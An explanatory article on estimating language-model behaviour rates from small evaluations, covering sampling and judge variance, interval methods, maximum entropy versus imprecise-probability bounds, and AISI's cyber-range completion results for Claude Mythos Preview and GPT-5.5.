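# Inferring a model's behaviour from few evaluations, and the uncertainty that remains

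## What an evaluation samples and what is inferred from it

Evaluators test a language model by giving it a set of prompts and counting how many of its answers show a particular behaviour, such as a correct solution, a refusal or dangerous advice. The count describes only the answers in the test, but developers, regulators and customers mostly want to know how the model will answer future questions. They have to infer this from the sample, much as pollsters and factory inspectors do.

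Suppose a team sends 500 prompts to a model, takes one answer to each, and finds five of the answers harmful. It reports that the model gives harmful answers 1% of the time. That figure is correct for the test, but it is incomplete as a claim about the model because the team hasn't specified which population of occasions it applies to. The team wants to estimate a behaviour rate, which is the share of occasions, in a stated population of occasions, on which a model shows a stated behaviour. The same model may have a quite different rate in another population.

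For most decisions, the population that matters is the population of use, meaning the situations a claim has to cover and how often each occurs. Reliability engineers call this the operational profile. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) give a partial profile for OpenAI's chatbot. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations, took one message from each and used a language model to sort the messages by topic. Computer programming made up 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%.

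Suppose, with invented rates, that a model gives harmful advice in 5% of its answers about relationships and personal reflection and never on any other topic. A team worried about such conversations devotes 100 of its 500 test prompts to them and finds about five harmful answers, a rate of 1%. With ChatGPT's mix of topics, where this topic makes up 1.9%, the rate would be roughly 0.1%. If every prompt were on this topic, it would be 5%. Each rate is correct for its own mix of prompts, but a reader who sees only "1%" cannot tell which mix produced it.

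The reader would also want to know how the team selected the 500 prompts from the population. The team may have drawn them at random from logs, written them itself, or kept the ones that had caused trouble before. It also matters how many answers the team took per prompt and who or what was the judge (the person, rule or model that decides whether an output shows the behaviour).

### Where chance enters

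If the team repeats its test with fresh prompts, it will probably not find exactly five harmful answers again. One reason is that some prompts are far more likely than others to produce the behaviour. Another is that the model's output is generated partly at random, so the same prompt can get nine harmless answers and then a harmful tenth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that the prompt produces the behaviour. If each occasion of use consists of one prompt and one answer, the behaviour rate is the average elicitation probability over the population of use.

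Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out how the two sources combine. He treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. With n prompts and K answers to each, the variance of the estimated rate (the average squared distance by which chance throws it off) is

(variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt ÷ K) ÷ n.

K, the number of answers per prompt, divides only the second term, so increasing it reduces the variance from the randomness of the answers but not the variance from the choice of prompts. Adding prompts reduces both. In Miller's worked example, each answer is right or wrong, and the probability of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. Compared with one answer per prompt, two answers cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more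 than two thirds.

How much it helps to repeat questions depends on what one wants to estimate. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured the variation from the randomness of answers and from the choice of questions across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. When two models answer the same questions, the randomness of their answers usually contributes more variation than the choice of questions. Similar models tend to get the same questions wrong, which cancels much of the variation between questions when the models are compared. That variation remains when one estimates a single model's behaviour rate. Wang also points out that rerunning a test on the same questions cannot reveal the variation due to the choice of questions, even if the results barely change between runs.

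This is why ten answers to each of 50 prompts are not 500 independent observations. If the team samples this way and again finds five harmful answers in 500, they might come from five different prompts or all from one. The usual measure of precision is the standard error, the typical gap between an estimate and the true rate due to chance. A formula that treats the 500 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.44 percentage points in both cases. Miller advises averaging the answers to each prompt first, then computing the standard error across the 50 averages. That gives 0.43 points when the harmful answers come from five prompts and 1.0 point when they all come from one. In the second case, the team has learned that one prompt in 50 is bad, and the next 50 might contain no such prompts, or three.

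Survey statisticians encountered the problem of correlated answers long ago, when they interviewed several people in one household. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses their correction, Leslie Kish's design effect: 1 + ρ(k − 1), where k is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations. For 500 answers, ten to each of 50 prompts, that number is 500 with no correlation, about 91 with a correlation of one half, and 50 with perfect correlation.

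Like answers, prompts can come in related groups. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has several questions about each passage, so a model confused by one passage will get several answers wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. If a set of 500 prompts consists of 50 requests, each paraphrased ten ways, a standard error that treats the prompts as independent may also be too small.

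The choice of prompts adds no uncertainty only when the conclusion is limited to those prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, the US standards agency, discusses the difference this makes. NIST's summary, *New Report*, calls a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark "benchmark accuracy" and its accuracy over the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy needs wider intervals, and some pairs of models that differ clearly in benchmark accuracy do not differ clearly in generalized accuracy. Most claims about a model's behaviour in use also extend beyond the tested questions, whether or not the people making them realise it.

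The judge is a further source of variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked language models to score the same material repeatedly and attributed 44.7% of the variance in scores to noise within a question. Repeated judging averages out this noise but does not correct a judge's consistent bias, which can be large. *CyclicJudge* (2026) compared several judges on MindEval, a test built on simulated therapy sessions, and found that differences between judges produced an order of magnitude more variation than either the scenarios or the model's own randomness.

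When a behaviour is rare, even a small bias in the judge is enough to ruin the result. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will report about five harmful ones in a sample of 500 harmless answers, which would account for the team's entire finding. In a sample of 50,000 it will report about 500, and the false 1% rate will look better established because the sample is larger. A related problem arises when the judge behaves partly at random. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the estimated probability then describes the whole evaluation pipeline, of which the model is only a part.

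### From a count to a range of rates

Even if the team had drawn its 500 prompts independently from the population of prompts the model receives in use, taken one answer to each, and used a judge who never errs, five harmful answers would not establish that the true rate is 1%.

One can begin with the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed result as a function of the true rate. The probability of getting five harmful answers in 500 would be about 18% if the true rate were 1%, about 4% if it were 2%, and less than one in a million if it were 5%. These figures are probabilities of the data given each rate, though people often misread them as probabilities of the rates themselves.

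A confidence interval is a range calculated by a procedure that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated tests, commonly 95%. The standard method, which Miller recommends for large evaluations, takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 0.1% to 1.9%. With only five harmful answers, this method is a rough approximation. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution, which describes such counts, gives about 0.3% to 2.3%. Because the 95% describes the procedure over repeated tests, it doesn't give the probability that this particular interval contains the true rate, which is what most readers want to know.

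To get a probability distribution for the unknown rate of harmful answers, an evaluator has to supply a prior, the distribution before the test results come in. Combining the prior with the likelihood of the results gives the posterior, the distribution after the test. Kher and colleagues use a convenient family of priors, the beta distributions, whose two parameters act like counts of harmful and harmless answers from an earlier test. With a Beta(α, β) prior, r harmful answers in n give a Beta(α + r, β + n − r) posterior. Under a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), all rates from 0 to 100% are equally probable. After five harmful answers in 500, the posterior is Beta(6, 496), with a mean of 1.2%. Its 95% credible interval, a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability, runs from about 0.4% to 2.3%.

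That is close to the exact confidence interval, as is usual with a flat prior and this much data. The agreement is only limited reassurance, because the result also depends on the prior. An evaluator who is already convinced that the model is very safe might start from Beta(1, 999), which is equivalent to having seen a thousand earlier answers, one of them harmful. The same five harmful answers then give an interval of about 0.15% to 0.8%, which excludes the 1% the team observed. Whether that interval is reasonable depends on where the prior came from.

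### What more testing does not settle

All of these ranges express sampling uncertainty, which comes from observing only some of the occasions. It shrinks slowly with more tests, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent prompts. Using 50,000 prompts instead of 500 would reduce the team's standard error from 0.44 to 0.044 percentage points.

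The team would then know very precisely the rate in the population its prompts came from. If it wrote the prompts itself, that population is the prompts this team tends to write. The extra 49,500 prompts don't reduce the uncertainty about whether people at large ask anything similar. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the same distinction within the evaluation itself. Variation from test items, wordings and repeated runs shrinks as an evaluator gathers more data under one design. The effect of a chosen scoring method shrinks only if the evaluator tries several designs, and no formula for the standard error will show that effect.

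Using prompts from real use helps, but even a company with full access to its logs samples only part of its population. Chatterji and colleagues left out users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, users who gave their age as under 18, people who had not logged in, and banned accounts. These exclusions are sensible for a study of ordinary use, but the banned accounts may be the ones that matter most for a study of misuse. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a later and regularly updated release, covers only plans that individuals manage, and OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use. The mix of requests also changes over time. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1%. A set of prompts that matched use in July 2024 would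 today give writing more than one and a half times its proper weight. Only particular cases can show how badly tests can misrepresent use, and in which direction.

### The difference in scale

Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. Chatterji and colleagues counted 2,627 million messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025, about five million for every prompt in the team's test. The numbers have probably grown, as OpenAI has since announced more than 1 billion active users across all its products (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026).

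At this scale, even a modest range of rates covers a wide range of counts. If the team's prompts did represent those messages, a rate between 0.3% and 2.3% would mean between 9 million and 61 million harmful answers a day. Rare behaviours are even harder to estimate. A behaviour that occurs once in a million answers has about one chance in two thousand of appearing in a test of 500, but would occur some 2,600 times a day in use.

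Jones and colleagues distinguish this from the problem of unrepresentative tests. Even when the test prompts come from exactly the same distribution as the prompts in use, a rare behaviour has more chances to occur in use because there are more prompts. If one occurrence would be a disaster, the evaluator may need to estimate the probability that the behaviour occurs at least once in all future use, rather than its average rate. That probability can depend on a few unusual prompts that a small test is very likely to miss.

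An evaluator can express this uncertainty by reporting every rate consistent with the data, or by choosing one suitably spread-out probability distribution over the rates. Either way, the evaluator must decide what can be claimed about untested occasions after ten attempts at a task, or several hundred harmless answers in a row, and how much uncertainty to attach to the claim.

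## Two ways to represent what limited data leave open

Suppose a judge scores a very large number of a model's outputs for harm, giving 0 to a harmless output, 1 to a mildly harmful one and 2 to a severe one. The developer reports only the mean score, 0.5. A reader who wants to know how often the model produces severe outputs can use two facts: the shares of 0s, 1s and 2s add up to 1, and the share of 1s plus twice the share of 2s is 0.5.

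If s is the share of severe outputs, the share of mild ones must be 0.5 − 2s and the share of harmless ones 0.5 + s. No share can be negative, so s lies between 0 and 25%. If s is 0, half the outputs are harmless and half are mildly harmful, while if s is 25%, three quarters are harmless and a quarter are severe. The report is consistent with both models, though few people would consider them equally safe.

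A reader using the minimal-assumption approach reports the range, 0 to 25%. With the maximum-uncertainty approach, the reader finds the most spread-out distribution with a mean of 0.5, which gives a severe share of 11.6%. The two names are labels for families of methods, not organised schools, and methods within one family can give different answers to the same question.

### Maximum entropy

The usual measure of how spread out a distribution is comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. For three shares p₀, p₁ and p₂, the Shannon entropy is

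H = −(p₀ ln p₀ + p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂),

where ln is the natural logarithm and a share of zero contributes nothing. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, about 1.10 here, when all three outcomes are equally common. Among the distributions with a mean of 0.5, it is 0.69 when no output is severe and 0.56 when a quarter are, with a peak in between.

To find the peak, one writes all three shares in terms of s and sets the slope of H to zero:

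2 ln(0.5 − 2s) − ln(0.5 + s) − ln s = 0.

This is the same as p₁² = p₀p₂, so the ratio of mild to harmless outputs must equal the ratio of severe to mild ones. If x is that ratio, the shares are proportional to 1, x and x², and their mean is (x + 2x²)/(1 + x + x²). Setting the mean to 0.5 and multiplying out gives

3x² + x − 1 = 0,

whose positive solution is x = (√13 − 1)/6, or about 0.434. The terms 1, 0.434 and 0.189 add up to 1.623. Dividing each by that total gives shares of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%.

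The case for choosing this distribution goes back to the physicist Jaynes, whose *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957) called the maximum-entropy estimate "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". On his view, a reader who picks any other distribution with the same mean adds information that the report doesn't contain. He also held that such estimates are the best the available information permits, even if experiment disagrees with them. The figure of 11.6% is therefore a claim about what to believe given the mean, with no guarantee of how often such figures turn out to be right.

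A counting argument leads to the same place. Suppose there are only 12 outputs and their scores add up to 6, which again makes the mean 0.5. Four combinations of scores are possible, and some can occur in many more orders than others:

| Severe | Mild | Harmless | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 924 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 3,960 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2,970 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 220 |

If all 8,074 orders are equally probable, the expected share of severe outputs is 10.9%. With more outputs, nearly all the orders have shares close to the maximum-entropy ones, and the expected share approaches 11.6%. *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy* (Grove, Halpern and Koller, 1994) proves a general version of this result for statements about the properties of individuals, such as how many patients have jaundice. The connection with entropy seems to disappear for statements about relations between individuals,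 such as who infected whom.

### Flat priors and Jeffreys priors

Another way to express maximum uncertainty is to put a spread-out prior on the unknown shares themselves, such as a flat prior, which makes every combination of the three shares equally probable. Learning that the mean is exactly 0.5 then leaves s equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 25%. Its expected value is 12.5%, and its 95% credible interval runs from 0.6% to 24.4%. The expected value is close to the maximum-entropy answer, but the interval also shows how little the mean narrows down s.

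The two calculations start from different priors. One objection in the discussion of *The Zen of Maxent as a Generalization of Bayes Updates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is that a Bayesian would take a distribution over whole sequences of results and update it on the average, which is a very different procedure from maximising entropy subject to a constraint. As the counting argument shows, the two procedures can still give the same answer if every sequence is equally probable at the start. But under that prior, earlier results don't change the probabilities of later ones. After 100 severe outputs in a row, the probability that the next one is severe is still one third. Under the flat prior on the shares, it is 101/103, or 98%.

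For a behaviour that either occurs or doesn't, the flat prior is the Beta(1, 1) distribution, which Kher and colleagues use. After k occurrences in n independent trials, the posterior mean is (k + 1)/(n + 2), known as Laplace's rule of succession. The prior's weakness is that it is flat on the rate but not on the odds or the logarithm of the rate, and the data give no reason to prefer one scale over another.

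Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule for constructing priors that gives the same result on every scale. For a rate θ, the prior density is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which is the Beta(½, ½) distribution. It puts more weight than the flat prior on rates near 0 and 100%, and the posterior mean after k harmful answers in n becomes (k + ½)/(n + 1). For five harmful answers in 500, the flat prior gives a mean of 1.2% and the Jeffreys prior 1.1%. For one harmful answer in six, they give 25% and 21%. An evaluator with hundreds of observations can often ignore the choice of prior, unless the behaviour is so rare that the test contains few or no examples of it.

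### How the answer depends on the categories

The oldest objection to all these methods is that the answer depends on how one divides up the possible outcomes. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (Grünwald, 2013) gives the example of two people who know only the list of possible outcomes. Mr X distinguishes outcomes 1, 2 and 3, and gives outcome 1 a probability of 1/3. Mrs Y can tell only whether the outcome is 1 or something else, so she gives outcome 1 a probability of 1/2.

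The same thing happens with the harm scores. Suppose the developer splits the outputs that score 0 into refusals and harmless answers, which makes four categories. The maximum-entropy shares for the three scores are now proportional to 2, x and x². The mean of 0.5 requires 3x² + x − 2 = 0, so x = 2/3, and the share of severe outputs rises from 11.6% to 14.3%, although the developer has learned nothing new about severe outputs. The range of possible shares, 0 to 25%, doesn't change.

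Grünwald replies that the calculation always relies on an underlying measure, a way of counting the outcomes before any constraint applies. If Mrs Y counts "something else" as two outcomes, she also gets 1/3. The objection has little force when there is a natural way to count, as there sometimes is, for example with the six faces of a die. When there isn't, he suggests counting the possible values of the quantity whose average one knows. In the example, these are the scores 0, 1 and 2, and counting them gives 11.6% again, however the developer subdivides the harmless outputs.

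The remedy makes the answer stable but doesn't make it correct. Grünwald proves that a known average fixes the average of another quantity only if the second is a linear function of the first (plus a constant) over the possible outcomes. If each point of harm score takes a reviewer ten minutes, an average score of 0.5 means an average review time of five minutes per output under every allowed distribution. The average score doesn't fix the share of severe outputs, because raising an output's score from 0 to 1 adds no severe outputs, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds one. Some questions, such as what share of outputs are refusals, couldn't be answered even if every output's score were known. For these, Grünwald considers any specific guess basically arbitrary and advises against using maximum entropy at all.

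### When the mean is only an estimate

Maximum entropy treats the mean as an exact constraint, but in practice the mean usually comes from a sample. Grove and colleagues give the example of a database containing the statistic that 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis. If that figure were exact, the number of patients with jaundice would have to be a multiple of five. They therefore treat such figures as approximate, with a tolerance for each.

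The tolerance can matter a great deal. If the developer scored only 20 independent outputs, and their scores vary about as much as the maximum-entropy shares imply, the standard error of the mean is about 0.16. A rough 95% interval for the true mean is then 0.2 to 0.8. The maximum-entropy share of severe outputs is 2.6% at the lower end and 24% at the upper end. Under minimal assumptions, the severe share can be anything from zero to half the mean, so allowing for this interval raises its upper limit from 25% to 40%.

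*The Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (Bogert and Kothe, 2023) describes an older method of allowing for small samples. It accepts every distribution whose mean lies within a tolerance range, then selects the one with the highest entropy. If the uniform distribution is among them, the method selects it, which means the data were too weak to be informative. With 20 harm scores and a tolerance range of 0.2 to 0.8 for the mean, the method selects a mean of 0.8, because that is closest to the uniform distribution's mean of 1. The estimated share of severe scores is then 24%, twice the share for an exact mean of 0.5.

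The method pulls the answer towards equal shares from either side, so it is not inherently cautious. If the 20 outputs had averaged 1.5, the method would have made the model look less harmful than the sample did.

Bogert and Kothe propose a new principle for noisy observers, such as a judge who sometimes mislabels outputs. In their example, a message has one of three values, but the receiver sees only one of two signals. The second signal appears 45% of the time when the message has its second value and 5% of the time otherwise. If this signal makes up 10% of all signals, the second value must account for 12.5% of messages, because 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.1. The receiver also knows that the second and third values are equally common, so the shares are 75%, 12.5% and 12.5%. Where several distributions still fit, the principle is to choose the one with the highest entropy.

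To apply this principle to a judge, an evaluator would need the judge's error rates and a precise estimate of how often each label occurs. The principle therefore helps more with a noisy judge who has seen many outputs than with a perfect judge who has seen 20.

### Reporting everything the data allow

The minimal-assumption approach owes much to the economist Charles Manski, who asked what can be learned from survey and treatment data when some outcomes are missing. Suppose that, of 500 answers, a judge finds five harmful and can't grade 20 because they break off midway. The rate of harmful answers in the sample is then between 1%, if none of the 20 would have been harmful, and 5%, if all of them would have been. An evaluator who tests another 50,000 prompts and again can't grade 4% of the answers will still have a range four percentage points wide. In this situation, called partial identification,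 more data of the same kind reduce the sampling uncertainty but do not narrow the range.

Assumptions can narrow the range. If the evaluator assumes that the broken-off answers are harmful at most ten times as often as the others, the upper limit falls from 5% to 1.4%. Manski advises starting with the weakest assumptions and adding stronger ones openly, since each addition narrows the range but makes the conclusion harder to believe. Readers who reject the factor of ten can still use the 5% limit.

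Bounds of this kind show which rates are possible, but not how probable each one is. In *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, Peter Walley (1996) extended the idea to prediction from a sample when there is no prior information. His example was drawing marbles from a closed bag without knowing which colours it might contain. He argued that conclusions in such a case should not depend on how one lists the possible outcomes, but that they do under objective Bayesian methods, which rely on a standard prior such as the flat one.

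In *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, a tutorial on Walley's method, Bernard (2006) takes the draws blue, green, blue, blue, green, red and asks for the probability that a future draw is red. A flat prior gives 2/8, or 25%, if the categories are "red" and "not red", and 2/9, or 22%, if they are red, blue and green. If red stands for harmful answers, blue for refusals and green for safe answers, the estimated probability of harm depends on whether the evaluator counts refusals separately from safe answers.

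Walley's solution is a credal set, a set of probability distributions that one uses together because none of them is justified on its own. For a behaviour that either occurs or doesn't, it goes by the name of the imprecise beta model. It contains every prior of the form Beta(st, s(1 − t)), where t is the expected rate before any data and can be anything between 0 and 1. The number s is the same for all of them and gives the prior's weight, measured in observations. After k occurrences in n trials, the posterior mean for a given t is (k + st)/(n + s). Letting t run from 0 to 1 gives a range from

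k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s).

Before any data, the range for the probability of a harmful answer is 0 to 100%. With one harmful answer in six and s = 2, it is 12.5% to 37.5%, however the evaluator classifies the harmless answers. With five harmful answers in 500, it is 1.0% to 1.4%.

That last range shows how much the posterior mean depends on the prior, but it leaves out most of the sampling uncertainty. To include both, an evaluator can compute a credible interval for every prior in the set and report the lowest and highest limits. For five in 500, this gives about 0.3% to 2.6%, slightly wider than the interval from the flat prior alone.

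### Why some assumptions have to stay

The imprecise beta model still requires someone to choose s. Allowing every possible prior would remove this assumption, but the range would then stay at 0 to 100% however much data we collected. The set would include a prior equivalent to a trillion earlier harmless answers and another equivalent to a trillion harmful ones, and 500 test results would barely move either. Fixing s excludes such priors. With s = 2, no prior in the set counts for more than two observations, so 500 test results will far outweigh it.

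Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005), in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, found that even this isn't enough when the observer can make mistakes. They gave the observer a fixed probability of mislabelling each kind of outcome. In one example, s = 2 and the only two observations have the same label. If mistakes are impossible, the probability that the next outcome is of that kind lies between 50% and 100%. With any chance of a mistake, however small, the range is 0% to 100%. More observations don't help, and neither does replacing the fixed error probability with a distribution over possible values.

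The cause is a small group of extreme priors. Suppose t is almost zero, so that harmful answers are almost impossible, and the judge labels two answers harmful. Someone with this prior will conclude that the judge was wrong both times, because even an unlikely error by the judge is far more probable than a harmful answer. For any error probability above zero, the set contains some prior so extreme that the judge's labels barely change it. In an example with 35 observations and a 20% error rate, Piatti and colleagues show that the estimate is close to 34% for nearly all values of t and rises to 100% only when t exceeds 0.99999.

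One solution is to exclude the extreme priors. In the two-observation example, with a 1% chance of error, limiting t to between 0.01 and 0.99 gives a range of 48% to 99.5%, almost the same as with a perfect observer. This is reasonable for many purposes, but less suitable for rare behaviours, because the evaluator may need to take seriously an expected rate below 1%.

A more practical remedy is to rule out some labelling errors, since the theorem depends on which errors are possible. The lower limit for harm rises above zero if the evaluator observes at least one label that only a harmful answer can receive. An evaluator can come close to this by having people check every answer the judge flags, until false alarms are practically impossible. The upper limit falls below 100% only if the evaluator observes a label that no harmful answer can receive. This is harder to arrange because people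 would also have to check the unflagged answers, and there are usually far more of them.

### From a range to a decision

Suppose each severe output costs the developer 100 units, and a filter that stops all severe outputs would cost 15 units per output. Without the filter, the expected cost per output is 100 times the severe share, so the filter is worth buying if that share exceeds 15%. If the share is 11.6%, the developer should do without the filter. The range of 0 to 25% includes values on both sides of 15%, so it doesn't settle the choice, which is a common complaint about the minimal-assumption approach.

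We also need a decision rule. A well-known one is Γ-minimax, where Γ (gamma) is the set of allowed distributions. It selects the action whose highest expected loss over the set is lowest. Here it favours the filter, which costs 15 units whatever happens, while going without could cost 25. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, study this rule but warn that minimax methods have problems of their own. One is that the choice depends only on the worst case. If the filter cost 24 units, the rule would still favour it, although buying it would reduce the expected loss only if the severe share were between 24% and 25%.

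Critics also argue that a single prior is enough, because anyone who buys the filter acts as if they believed the severe share is above 15%, and might as well state that belief and defend it. This is a serious argument when the person who analyses the data also makes the decision, but evaluators often report to people whose costs they don't know. A developer with a cheap filter and a regulator worried about the worst case can both use the range. If evaluators report 11.6% instead, they settle for both readers a question that the data left open.

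The critics can answer that a single prior can still produce a range of values. The flat prior on the shares gave an interval of 0.6% to 24.4%, nearly the whole possible range. But the probabilities within that range come entirely from the prior. Every value of s from 0 to 25% fits the mean equally well, so learning the mean more precisely will never show whether 5% is more likely than 20%. In ordinary estimation, people with different priors gradually come to agree as the data accumulate, but here they would keep disagreeing about the severe share unless the developer published something besides the mean.

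### Where the two approaches meet

For one kind of decision, the maximum-entropy distribution is also the best choice against the worst case. Suppose a forecaster must state probabilities for the three scores before a judge reveals the score of one output. The forecaster's loss is −ln q, where q is the probability they gave to the score that occurred. This logarithmic loss is small when q is high and infinite when q is zero. The forecaster knows that the mean is 0.5 and wants to minimize the highest possible expected loss.

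If the forecaster states the maximum-entropy shares, the loss is 0.48 for a score of 0 and rises by 0.83 for each further point. Because the steps are equal, the expected loss depends only on the mean score, so it is 0.48 + 0.83 × 0.5, or about 0.90, whichever allowed distribution is true. Any other forecast has a higher expected loss than this when the maximum-entropy distribution is the true one, because a forecaster minimises the expected logarithmic loss only by stating the true probabilities. A forecaster who chose the midpoint of the range, a severe share of 12.5%, could have an expected loss of up to 0.93.

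The mathematician Flemming Topsøe described this connection in 1979. Grünwald and Dawid present it as a possible justification for maximum entropy, but decline to advocate or criticise the method. The connection gives a reason to use the maximum entropy distribution even if one doubts that it is the best guess at the truth. Grünwald suggests regarding the distribution as "wrong yet useful", since it can be a reasonable basis for some predictions and a poor one for others.

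Logarithmic loss is appropriate for some real problems. It measures the length of a message under an efficient code, and it determines how fast a gambler's capital grows if they reinvest everything after each bet. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) uses the same guarantee to predict how players in a game will behave from a few observations. It assumes that the predicted behaviour should leave the players with no more regret than their observed behaviour did, whatever their preferences, and selects the maximum-entropy distribution that meets this condition. This distribution has the lowest worst-case logarithmic loss among those that meet the condition. The guarantee does not hold if the players don't satisfy the condition.

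The worst-case distribution depends on the loss. Grünwald and Dawid define a generalised entropy for any decision problem as the lowest expected loss that someone who knew the true distribution could achieve. They work through a case with three equally spaced outcomes and a known mean, which matches the harm scores. For each loss, the most uncertain distribution the mean permits is the one with the highest generalised entropy. Its severe share is 11.6% under the logarithmic loss and 8.3% under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. The severe share is zero if the forecaster names a single score and loses one point for being wrong.

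In the filter decision, someone who knew the severe share, s, would lose 100s units or 15 units, whichever was less. This smaller loss is the generalised entropy, and it is highest for every severe share from 15% to 25%. The worst-case argument that produced 11.6% therefore now leads to a figure of at least 15% and to buying the filter.

The gap matters most when one outcome would be catastrophic. Under the maximum-entropy forecast, a severe output adds 2.15 to the forecaster's logarithmic loss, about four and a half times the 0.48 added by a harmless one. But the real harm from a severe output might be millions of times greater than the harm from any other. If a developer multiplies that harm by the forecast's 11.6% probability of a severe output, the resulting expected loss has no worst-case guarantee, and the true expected loss could be more than twice as high.

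## Three completions in ten attempts at a simulated network attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has some of them attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. To finish one range, "The Last Ones", a model must complete a chain of 32 steps that ends in control of a whole corporate network. The network has four subnets and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

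In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished the range in three of ten attempts. No model had finished it before. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

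The conditions favoured the models. AISI told them to attack and gave them access to the network from the start. The network had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off alarms. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The behaviour rate here is the share of attempts on which a model would finish this range under these conditions if AISI repeated the test indefinitely.

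### What three in ten supports

If the ten attempts were independent and each had the same probability of success, the observed rate of 30% has a standard error of 14.5 percentage points. The normal approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives a 95% interval of 1.6% to 58.4%.

The lower end of that interval, 1.6%, is not believable. If that were the true rate, the chance of three or more completions in ten would be less than one in 2,000. The method fails because it draws a symmetrical interval around 30%, using the standard error for a rate of 30%. Results vary much less when the true rate is near zero, so three completions are stronger evidence against such a rate than the method implies.

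The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, avoids this by checking each possible rate against the result. To find the lower limit, the method excludes any rate at which the chance of three or more completions is below 2.5%. At a rate of 5% that chance is 1.2%, so the method excludes 5%. It keeps 10%, where the chance is 7%, and the lower limit falls between the two at 6.7%, where the chance is 2.5%. The upper limit is 65.2%, the rate at which the chance of three or *fewer* completions is 2.5%.

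The exact interval has at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is. Its coverage is usually higher, because the number of completions must be a whole number and so the coverage can't be set to exactly 95%. If the true rate were 30%, the exact interval would contain it after zero to six completions, which would happen 98.9% of the time. The normal interval would contain it only after two to six completions, which would happen 84% of the time.

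After three completions in ten attempts, a flat prior gives a Beta(4, 8) posterior for the completion rate, with a mean of 33% and a 95% credible interval of 10.9% to 61.0%. The Wilson interval, from 1927, gives almost the same range without a prior. It includes every rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 30%, calculating the standard error separately for each rate, whereas the normal approximation calculates it once from the observed rate.

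| Method | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1.6% to 58.4% | 29.6% to 90.4% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 6.7% to 65.2% | 26.2% to 87.8% |
| Wilson | 10.8% to 60.3% | 31.3% to 83.2% |
| Flat prior | 10.9% to 61.0% | 30.8% to 83.3% |

The imprecise beta model with s = 2 puts the posterior mean for three in ten between 25% and 42%, so a prior worth two observations still affects the estimate after ten attempts. But the choice of method matters much less than the number of attempts. On any of these calculations, the rate at which the first checkpoint finishes the range could be anywhere from about one in ten to more than half.

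### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Miller proposed that evaluators report normal-approximation intervals, but assumed a large number of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) responded in *Position* that many evaluations of advanced skills have only tens of questions, because good ones are expensive to write. They used simulations to test how the intervals perform at that size.

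They drew 100 true success rates at random, with every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. For each rate they generated 200 artificial sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for 80,000 sets in all. They then computed intervals by several methods and counted how often each contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time. For the same set-up, the share is about 87% with 30 questions, 77% with ten and 50% with three, by exact calculation.

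Most of the shortfall at ten questions comes from evaluations in which the model fails every question or answers every one correctly. When every true rate is equally likely, so is every count of successes from zero to ten, so these two results have a combined probability of 2 in 11. In both cases the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, which misses the true rate. These misses account for 18 of the 23 percentage points by which coverage falls short of 100%. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also produces a single point in these cases and also performed poorly.

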